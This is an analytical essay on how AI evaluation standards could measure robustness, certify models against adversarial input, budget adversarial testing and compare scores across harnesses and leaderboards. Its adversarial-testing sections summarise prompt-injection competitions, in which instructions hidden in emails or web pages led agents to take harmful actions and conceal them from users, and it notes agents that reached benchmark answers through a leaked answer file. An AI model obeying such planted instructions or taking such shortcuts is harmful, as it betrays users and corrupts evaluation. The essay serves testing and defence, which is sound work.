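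The comparison with chance is weaker than it looks because it assumes that failures occur at random. A model that always failed on the same three reviews in 100 would be perfectly consistent without being especially resistant to noise.

Like outcome consistency, the measure gives a perfect score for repeating the same failure. A similar problem affects a second set of results the researchers use, from a benchmark of questions about tables. On its financial questions, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, but the highest robustness score, at 0.63. The benchmark measures robustness by how much the score on each question varies, so a model that nearly always fails appears robust.

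### The case that reliability lags behind

Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents instead of models that answer single questions. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* drew on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, many of which require web browsing, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench.

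Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers then tested it on five rewordings of each task, which imitated hurried users with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate tests, they introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, or changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. They measured robustness as the share of an agent's original accuracy that remained, so the fall from 90% to 84% would score 0.93.

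Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Most agents handled tool faults and format changes well, but rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96.

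The good results for tool faults may be partly due to a mild test. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Only about 2% of all calls would then return an error to the agent.

The tracker's published scores also allow a direct check of whether more accurate agents are more reliable. Across the 15 agents, the correlations with accuracy are:

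| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness, all three kinds | 0.31 |
| Robustness to rewording only | 0.12 |

Overall reliability therefore closely tracks accuracy, even though Rabanser and colleagues emphasise how slowly it has improved. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because predictability here is the Brier score, which gives an agent that always claims 100% confidence a score equal to its accuracy. The robustness figures support their argument much better. With only 15 agents, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

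Robustness also had little room to improve. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.92 for robustness, while the most accurate completed 80% and scored 0.97. The ratio can make a weak agent look robust because the agent has few successes to lose.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Mistakes in grading can distort reliability scores. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because another team had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was much higher on these 26 tasks than on the full set. Predictability also improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

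How each score is calculated explains much of this pattern. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident, which lowers its predictability score. If it gives the same right answer five times, it is marked wrong five times, but its consistency score is still perfect. Wrong keys also tend to cancel out of the robustness ratio. Suppose they turn a tenth of right answers into errors both before and after rewording. The fall in accuracy from 90% to 84% becomes a fall from 81% to 75.6%, and the ratio is still 0.93. They don't cancel out if the questions with wrong keys are unusually sensitive to wording.

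The researchers also corrected two problems in their own work. Their first formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Four successes in five runs, for example, scored 0, while the corrected formula gives 0.36. They also found ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers, including a file that contained the answer and copies of the benchmark online. They report that the general trend held after they made the corrections and added newer models, but the exact reliability scores from the first version are no longer a sound basis for a threshold.

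### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues studied rewording alone, with 13 models from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. They used a language model to reword questions from two factual datasets and two maths datasets. Automatic checks removed versions that were too similar to the original or changed its meaning. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both versions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset.

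Average accuracy typically changed by between 0 and 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. The results on individual questions were much less stable, as those for GPT-4.1 show:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original result differs from the most common result | Result differs between at least two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 14% | 30% |
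| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 5% | 8% |

The results give some support to both views. GPT-4.1 was steadier on the maths problems, where it was also more accurate. Larger Qwen models were steadier than smaller ones on average, and steadier still when they reasoned at length before answering. But even where accuracy on school maths was 94%, the wording affected the result on about one question in seven. Qwen-3 1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9% whether the researchers counted its result on the original wording or its most common result, yet those two results differed on 23% of the questions.

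If rewording only added random noise, average accuracy should rise about as often as it falls. On GSM8K, it fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have memorised the original wording, since GSM8K is an old public benchmark, or the rewritten problems may be harder to follow. A standard could avoid memorisation by using new questions and writing several versions of each from the start.

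Some of the instability may come from rounding rather than wording. The researchers chose settings that remove random sampling, but rounding can still make a hosted model's outputs vary at temperature zero. Their main measures compare different wordings without subtracting the changes that would occur if the same wording were repeated.

They also tried a remedy in which the model rewrites the question several times before answering. On SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers, but six also gave more wrong ones, because most of the models declined less often. Scoring by accuracy alone would again reward the guessing, since GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

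### Why the studies disagree

| | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues | Faghih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 open-weight | 15 commercial | 13 of both kinds |
| Tasks | Choosing a label or an option | Web research and customer service | Short factual answers and maths |
| Main measure of robustness | Same answer in all 24 settings | Share of accuracy kept after a change | Share of questions whose result changes |
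| Finding | Robustness closely follows accuracy | Robustness to rewording varies widely between models | Stronger models are steadier, but instability remains |

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies measure robustness. Suppose rewording costs a model 3% of its right answers on both an easy test and a hard one, taking it from 97% to about 94% and from 50% to 48.5%. The ratio of reworded to original accuracy is 0.97 on both tests. But a model's answers often vary more on hard questions, so it might give the same answer in all 24 settings on 85% of the easy questions and only 30% of the hard ones. A study using the accuracy ratio would find that robustness doesn't depend on difficulty, while a study measuring how often answers stay the same would find that it does. This fits the published results of Rabanser and colleagues, who found no systematic relationship between robustness and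 the difficulty of GAIA tasks.

The studies also make different comparisons. In the emergent-robustness study, nearly nine-tenths of the variation in accuracy is between datasets, with averages ranging from 97% on film reviews to 45% on graduate science. The finding that accuracy explains robustness therefore mainly concerns differences between tasks. A regulator usually needs to compare models on the same task, where accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. On a set of yes/no questions, for example, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by one point, but the larger model gave the same answer in all settings on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

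Agents also have more opportunities to go wrong. A model that misreads a multiple-choice question may still pick the right option, but an agent that misreads a research request may search for the wrong thing and base every later step on what it finds. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this as one reason rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench, where the agent has fewer sensible actions to choose from. Their rewordings may also have made the effect look larger, because the published protocol removes formatting errors and very short versions but doesn't check meaning as strictly as Faghih and colleagues did.

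Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and that researchers will keep building harder tests. This reply is weaker for tasks on which leading models are now nearly perfect, and none of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. But even perfect accuracy on one wording of each question would not guarantee robustness, because a model could still fail on other wordings.

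### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would calculate all the measures from the same models' answers to the same tasks. Researchers could test 20 models, including the latest commercial ones, on five tasks of different difficulty. Each task would have 500 new questions, each written in eight wordings that had been checked to mean the same thing, and each model would answer every wording three times. That makes 1.2 million answers, about nine times as many as in the emergent-robustness study. Agent tasks cost far more per run, so researchers could test them on a smaller scale.

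Repeated runs would separate the effect of wording from chance. Adding typing errors, dialects and tool faults one at a time would show whether each follows the same pattern.

The researchers would then use half the models to predict, from accuracy alone, how many percentage points the other half lose under each change. They would predict each task separately, so that differences in task difficulty could not produce the result. If the predictions were usually within one percentage point, a standard could omit separate robustness tests for models above a certain accuracy on that kind of task. If the losses of models with the same accuracy differed by five points or more, the standard would have to keep those tests.

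Until somebody runs such an experiment, a standard could include ordinary variation in the accuracy test itself. For the tax assistant, the tester would use questions as customers typed them, including spelling mistakes and dialects. The tester would also write 200 randomly chosen questions in five wordings each and report how many results changed, compared with how many changed when the same wording was repeated. Tool faults would still need a separate test because they rarely appear in an ordinary sample. Any customer group too small to affect the average, such as people who write in a second language, would also need its own test.

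## Whether a standard can demand protection against the worst input

Random changes to a question show how a model copes with ordinary variation, but some people search for the one input that makes it fail. A fraudster might hide instructions in an invoice that a customer uploads to the tax assistant. A customer might try wording after wording until the assistant approves a false deduction. Average robustness is the share of changes that a model withstands. Worst-case robustness requires it to withstand every change in a defined set. (The EU AI Act separates the causes too. As Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain, it deals with accidental causes under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.)

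### Ninety-nine per cent robust and mostly breakable

Suppose an assistant is tested on 100 tax questions, each reworded in 1,000 ways that keep its meaning. It fails on 11 rewordings of each of 90 questions and on none for the other ten. Its average robustness is about 99%, since it fails on 990 of the 100,000 rewordings. Its worst-case robustness is only 10%, since it answers every rewording correctly for just ten of the 100 questions.

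A tester who tries five random rewordings of one of the 90 weak questions has about a 5% chance of finding a failure. Someone who tries 300 has about a 98% chance, even if they learn nothing from the unsuccessful attempts.

The gap can be just as large in practice. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was about 91% on the original reviews, but fell to 20.1% when a program searched for synonym substitutions that would mislead it.

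### What a proof has to state

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 International Standard, covers the use of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. The developer describes the neural network as a mathematical function and states the requirement in mathematical terms. A program then looks for a proof, and it may find one, find a counterexample, or end without a conclusion.

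The requirement can be local or global. In the standard's example of a local requirement, a network that has correctly labelled a photograph as a car must give the same label to every version of that photograph rotated by up to five degrees. A proof of this would not cover any other photograph. A global requirement covers all possible inputs. It is easier to write for a system such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input is a physical quantity with a known range.

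Under the standard, the developer must define the domain by clear attributes and state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property that should hold. Two networks are comparable only if they do the same task and their proofs cover the same domain and objective. According to the standard, the number of valid English sentences is infinite, so a developer working with text has to set a limit such as a maximum length.

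*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of why a search for a proof can end without a conclusion. A network receives two numbers between −1 and 1, calculates their sum and their difference, and adds the two results. The output is always twice the first number, so it lies between −2 and 2. A fast method that tracks only the range of each result treats the sum and the difference as unrelated and calculates a range from −4 to 4. If the safe limit is 3, the network is safe but the method can't prove it. A slower method splits the inputs into smaller regions and checks each one, but the number of regions can grow exponentially.

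### A certificate for film reviews

A certificate of robustness states that no change within a defined set can alter the output for a particular input. Ye and colleagues produced certificates for film reviews with randomised smoothing, which replaces one answer from the model with a vote over many altered copies of the input:

1. For each word, the researchers list the synonyms that an attacker may use. They also make a larger set of up to 100 related words.
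2. A program makes many copies of the review, replacing each word with a random choice from its larger set.
3. The model labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the system's answer.
4. The program checks whether the winning label's lead is too big for any permitted synonyms to overturn.

The last step works because synonyms have similar sets of related words. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" share 95 of their 100. If an attacker swaps one for the other, the mix of random copies changes by at most 5%, so no label can gain or lose more than 5 percentage points of the vote. If the attacker may swap R words with the same overlap, the limit is

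q = 1 − 0.95ᴿ.

The winning label could lose a share q of the vote while the runner-up gains q, so the certificate holds if the lead is greater than 2q. With a vote of 90% to 10%, the lead is 0.80. The program can therefore issue a certificate for nine swaps, where 2q is about 0.74, but not for ten, where 2q is just over 0.80. Because the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies, the certificate has a confidence level, such as 99%.

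With BERT, the voting system was correct and certified on 87.35% of the film reviews, even if an attacker could replace every word with a synonym. That guarantee applies to the voting system, which has to run BERT many times for each review, not to BERT on its own.

More random variation can reduce accuracy. With a smaller network and sets of up to 100 related words, the method was correct on 88.1% of the original reviews and certifiably correct on 81.2%. With sets of up to 1,000 words, those figures fell to 67.5% and 65.1%, because the copies no longer resembled the reviews. Results also depend on the task, and the method could certify correct answers for only 24.9% of Amazon product reviews.

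### Why certificates do not yet cover a chatbot

Checking every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible questions of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a method that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try them all in the worst case. Their own approach translates a network into a simpler mathematical model, and it covers transformers (the type of network behind language models) with a single layer.

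Methods that analyse a network's internal calculations run out of memory or time. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit for proving the absence of hidden backdoors at roughly ten million parameters, while large language models have billions. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two processors and completed a proof for an image classifier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) rose to the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but verified only how the model closes quotation marks. The proof applies to a specially built version of the model and a declared set of prompts, and the researchers report a counterexample outside that set. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds numbers.

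Randomised smoothing works on larger models because it needs only their outputs. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies of each input and 95% confidence. The certified radius, which is the number of words anyone could change without changing the answer, averaged 1.58 for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school maths problems, fewer than a customer usually changes when rephrasing a tax question.

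The set of permitted changes is also hard to define. A list of synonyms might pair "wife" with "partner", but tax rules often treat married and unmarried couples differently, so the right answer may change. If the researchers leave the pair out, the certificate doesn't cover customers who use the words interchangeably. Wang and colleagues use software to discard altered copies whose meaning has changed. Their formula includes a factor for how well substitute words preserve the model's answer, and a lower value gives a larger certified radius. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of these judgements about meaning. It doesn't cover attacks that add a sentence instead of replacing words.

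Free text causes a further problem because voting requires matching answers, and two sound answers to a tax question rarely have the same wording. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, gives an example in which an answer's first word changes from "You" to "To" without affecting whether the answer is harmful. It proposes certifying that a model will not produce a particular harmful word or phrase. This works better for a list of banned phrases than for tax advice, where a model can state the same wrong deadline in many ways.

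*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates limits on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If a sample of 1,000 answers contains no harmful ones, the upper limit is about 0.5% at 99% confidence, calculated much as in the rule of three. The paper also calculates a lower limit by searching for harmful answers and adding up the model's probabilities of producing them. The lower limit is certain, but it can only show that the model is dangerous, not that it is safe. Both limits apply only to the prompt tested, and an attacker can choose a different one.

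The resulting ranges can be too wide to use. For one prompt with hostile additions, *Lumos* (2025) certified that a small Llama model's probability of answering safely was between 4% and 95%. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates limits that hold with certainty for each prompt, and evaluates five open-weight models on three safety tasks. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) includes larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covers whole conversations. But GPT-4o's certified safety after ten turns was 58% of its level after five. The main measure of harm also relied on refusal patterns and a list of unsafe keywords.

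### Searching under a budget

The alternative to a proof is adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a system fail and report how often they succeed. It works on any system, but a test that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its programming agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 hostile scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the firm's result applies to scenarios like its 72 and Rehberger had looked for a different one. For scenarios like those 72, by the rule of three, 720 independent runs without a failure would support a failure rate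 below about 0.4%, or below about 4% if each scenario counts only once.

Gray Swan ran a much larger search as a public competition with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants placed hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working, such as an email or a web page. An attack generally counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest success rates.

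| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Attack attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini failed in less than three times as many scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more to an attacker who needs only one success, and even the most resistant model failed in a third of them. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe current products. The competition also provides little evidence that more capable models are more resistant. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test had somewhat lower failure rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance.

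Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single hostile message can do, because participants knew more than most real attackers. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace until the end, so participants might have succeeded in more scenarios if the competition had run longer. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the rates.

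The number of attempts can greatly change the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 3.4% of roughly 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded. On a selected subset of that competition's material, a single query produced violations for 20–60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

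### What the test rules must fix

Suppose each attempt at a scenario has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success. A team that makes 500 attempts will find nothing about 61% of the time. With 5,000 attempts, it will find nothing less than 1% of the time. A developer who could choose the budget could therefore choose the result, so a standard has to set it. An invented set of rules for the tax assistant might look like this:

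| Rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant reveals another customer's data or files a return without approval |
| Scenarios | 40, written by people outside the company |
| Access | Testers see the assistant's instructions and tools but not the model's weights |
| Effort | 2,000 attempts per scenario, by people and software, who may adapt after each reply |
| Stopping rule | Stop a scenario once an attack works in at least three of ten repeats; otherwise use all 2,000 attempts |
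| Check on the testers | The same team must find eight of ten weaknesses planted in a practice version |
| Result | Number of scenarios broken, and how many attempts each one took |

The access rule matters because a tester who can see the instructions may find in an hour what an outsider would need weeks to find. A standard could reasonably give testers more access than attackers are likely to have, since instructions leak and attackers have more time. Repeating an attack shows whether it works reliably or succeeded by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, many did not work reliably even on the same model.

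The result counts scenarios because careless attempts can lower the success rate per attempt. If testers broke a scenario 20 times in 1,000 attempts and then added 9,000 careless ones that all failed, their success rate would fall from 2% to 0.2% even though the product had not improved.

### Guarantees, budgets and barriers

People who favour guarantees argue that a test can only rule out the attacks that somebody tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger searches for hostile inputs, adapted to each defence, got past published defences. Wang and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers must keep patching their models, and they see certificates as the way to end it.

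Nobody can yet prove a broad enough robustness guarantee for a whole chatbot. A standard that required a guarantee would either exclude every large language model or accept certificates that cover only trivial changes to the input, such as replacing one word. The requirement is more realistic for small components with a fixed set of outputs. If the tax company uses a small classifier to decide which messages go to a human adviser, it could certify that replacing words with synonyms from a list won't change the classifier's decision.

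Every developer can meet a requirement for testing under a fixed budget today, and buyers can compare the results. Critics object that real attackers aren't bound by the budget. As AI makes searching for attacks easier, 2,000 attempts will represent less and less effort. Supporters can answer that ratings for burglar-resistant safes have the same limitation but are still useful, because they show how long a safe withstood which tools. The standard would have to raise the budget regularly and forbid sellers from advertising a pass as proof of security. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, partly because fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly.

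Others would rely less on the model and more on the system around it. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. They conclude that training each model better won't be enough, and recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. The tax company could limit the assistant's database access to the records of the logged-in customer. Then no wording could make the assistant reveal another customer's data, and engineers could check this rule without analysing the language model.

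These barriers control actions, but they can't stop the assistant from stating a wrong deadline. They also make a product less useful, since an agent blocked from sending emails so that it can't be tricked into sending one also can't email a customer back. A second model that filters the output can catch some false or dangerous statements, but attackers may be able to mislead it too. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates a high-confidence upper limit on the risk of unsafe output, using the filtering model to judge what is unsafe, so the limit doesn't include any type of harm that model misses.

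A standard could therefore set different requirements for different kinds of failure. Where ordinary software can block a harmful action, such as opening another customer's file, the standard could require that software and a test of whether it works. Such software can't block harmful statements, so for these the standard could require testers to search for inputs that produce them, within a fixed budget, and limit the number of scenarios in which testers succeed. For the most serious harms, the limit could be zero.

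## Whether results can be compared across developers

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid-based games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the higher score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The lower score came from the setup that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses for every developer. A standard that applies to all developers has to specify which setup's score counts.

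### What each score answers

Both runs used the same model but different harnesses, and the harness determines what information the model retains during a game. A model that loses its record of earlier moves has to work out the rules again. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

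The 70.3% therefore shows how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays under the same minimal conditions as its competitors, and the 100% shows how well it plays with the memory features its developer built for it. The choice between them reverses the order of the two leading models:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
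| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(Fable's second score, from ARC Prize's *Results*, is far above its standard score, so it presumably comes from an adapted harness.) The adapted scores are also too close to the maximum to show much difference between the models.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is more misleading than comparing scores from the same one. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced a score of 99.9%, 92 points above the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The improvement on the standard harness was about 55 points, which is still very large.

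### What else moves a score

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a harness alone can move a result. Its scores on the benchmark's public games were:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | 38.3% |
| Schema, built by outside researchers | 95.4% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first difference. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of deleting them. The model then needed only a sixth as much output text.

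Schema is a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, but ARC Prize did not verify it. Anyone can play the public games, so the harness may work better on them than on hidden games.

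The number of attempts also affected the scores. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better score. A system with a 70% chance of winning any attempt at a game would win 91% of games if it could replay each loss once. Their Claude result of 99% combines first attempts by one model with reruns by another, so it doesn't measure the performance of either model alone.

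Reasoning effort can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the September model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting moved the standard score by up to 45 points but the adapted score by only about three, so adding a fixed correction to one score would not give the other. A lower setting does not always cost less. On the standard harness, the run with no reasoning cost about $50,000, almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort.

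A model's effort setting can also decide a close ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many tests. But Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Fable leads only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, so Fable's lead is of little use to a buyer who would never pay for maximum effort.

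Even when a model's weights are public, its scores can depend on which company hosts it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Simon Willison, 2025) describes tests of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics, averaged over 32 runs. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Amazon's service scored 83.3% and Microsoft's scored 80%. Microsoft traced its low score to older serving software that did not apply the requested reasoning effort.

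Safeguards affect some subjects far more than others, as Claude Fable 5's refusals on biology and cybersecurity showed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. A tester with access to both could measure the effect of safeguards more cleanly by asking both the same questions, because differences in their results would come mainly from the safeguards.

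Updates are the hardest of these factors to measure because outsiders may not know that one has happened. Scores for dated versions give some idea of how much an update can change results. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on the older ARC-AGI-2 test in September and a version marked 1017, for 17 October, at 78.1%. If DeepSeek had changed the model without changing its name, a tester who repeated the September test in late October could have mistaken the five-point rise for an error in the first result.

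### Identical conditions or the best each model can do

ARC Prize says its standard harness allows a consistent comparison across providers, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games in that harness. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex let them do so. On this view, the standard harness tests the model under a condition most customers never encounter.

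Testing models with the same software can still favor one developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol centered on whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the same rules would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

A model's best performance is also hard to define. OpenAI's own adjustments brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3% on the public games, and outsiders then got 95.4% from the same weights. A model's best score is only the best anyone has found so far, and a large company can pay more people to look for a better one. To compare best performance fairly, testers would give each developer the same budget for adjustments, allow only features that ordinary customers can use, and fix the settings before asking the final questions, which they would keep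 separate from those used for tuning.

ARC Prize has decided to publish both results, with the conditions labelled. For GPT-6 Astra, the best runs on the two harnesses cost about $26,000 and $19,000, so a small tester might not be able to afford both. A company that plans to build its own software around a model can learn from the gap between the results how much performance it could lose by leaving out the developer's memory features.

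For most standards, it is better to publish both scores, provided that nobody can quote either without its label. A standard that sets a pass mark must still specify which test condition counts. If the mark were 75% on ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 would pass on either harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra would pass only on the adapted one. A standard that limits failures in a particular use avoids this problem, because the model should then be tested in the product as customers receive it. The tax software company should test each candidate model inside its own assistant, with its own instructions and database, and neither published score can replace that test.

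### Private variants and published winners

Scores aren't comparable, even under matched conditions, if some developers can take a test many times in private and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating.

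The researchers found that a few companies had privately tested several variants of a model before releasing one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release in April 2025. To see how much luck affected ratings, they entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies received ratings 17 points apart.

Suppose all 27 of a company's variants are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true rating. A competitor that enters only one model will not, on average, have its rating inflated in this way.

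Access to data was unequal as well. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is indirect evidence about the live ranking, because ArenaHard responses are graded by a model rather than by people, as they are on the Arena.

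LMArena disputed several of the findings. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that a company that submits fewer has not been treated unfairly. It also argued that variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the highest-scoring one is not just picking the luckiest. Voting continues after release, which reduces the effect of early luck. If a variant had a 20-point lead from luck alone after 3,000 votes, another 9,000 votes would typically reduce the lead to about 5 points.

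The reply is reasonable about luck, but new votes don't remove the advantage of a variant tuned to please the site's voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry, an experimental version optimised for conversation, ranked second. The publicly downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it revised its own policies. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena also said it would change how it chooses which models to show voters.

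Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit the number of private variants and to stop developers from withdrawing scores. The same rules would suit any test that developers share. The published score should be for the released version, based on questions or votes collected after the developer chose that version, and should appear with the number of private attempts.

### What outsiders need to check a result

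A total score such as 84% gives an outsider almost nothing to check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) argues that testers should normally publish the content of each question, the test conditions, the model's response and the scores. Every test already produces this information, but testers usually discard it after calculating the total.

An outsider who has the results for each question can make a paired comparison between two developers' models, recalculate both scores under another scoring rule, or look for errors in the answer key. For example, the key may be wrong if most of the strongest models fail a question that weaker ones get right.

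To show that such releases are feasible, the researchers who proposed them built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It stores the original question separately from the text the model received. Keeping both would have helped with COMPL-AI's edited yes/no questions, because the edited question alone does not show that the prompt also contained the original question and its answer.

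Publishing the questions also makes contamination more likely. The researchers consider this risk manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores. Organizations that keep their test questions private could publish a code for each question, the settings, and whether each model answered correctly, and show the text only to an auditor. Outsiders could then compare models question by question, but they couldn't check the answer key.

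Some problems appear only in full logs. OpenAI found the cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score by examining its attempts at the games. The model spent a long time on each move and made little progress because it had lost its earlier reasoning. Per-game scores would have shown that the model was failing, but not the cause.

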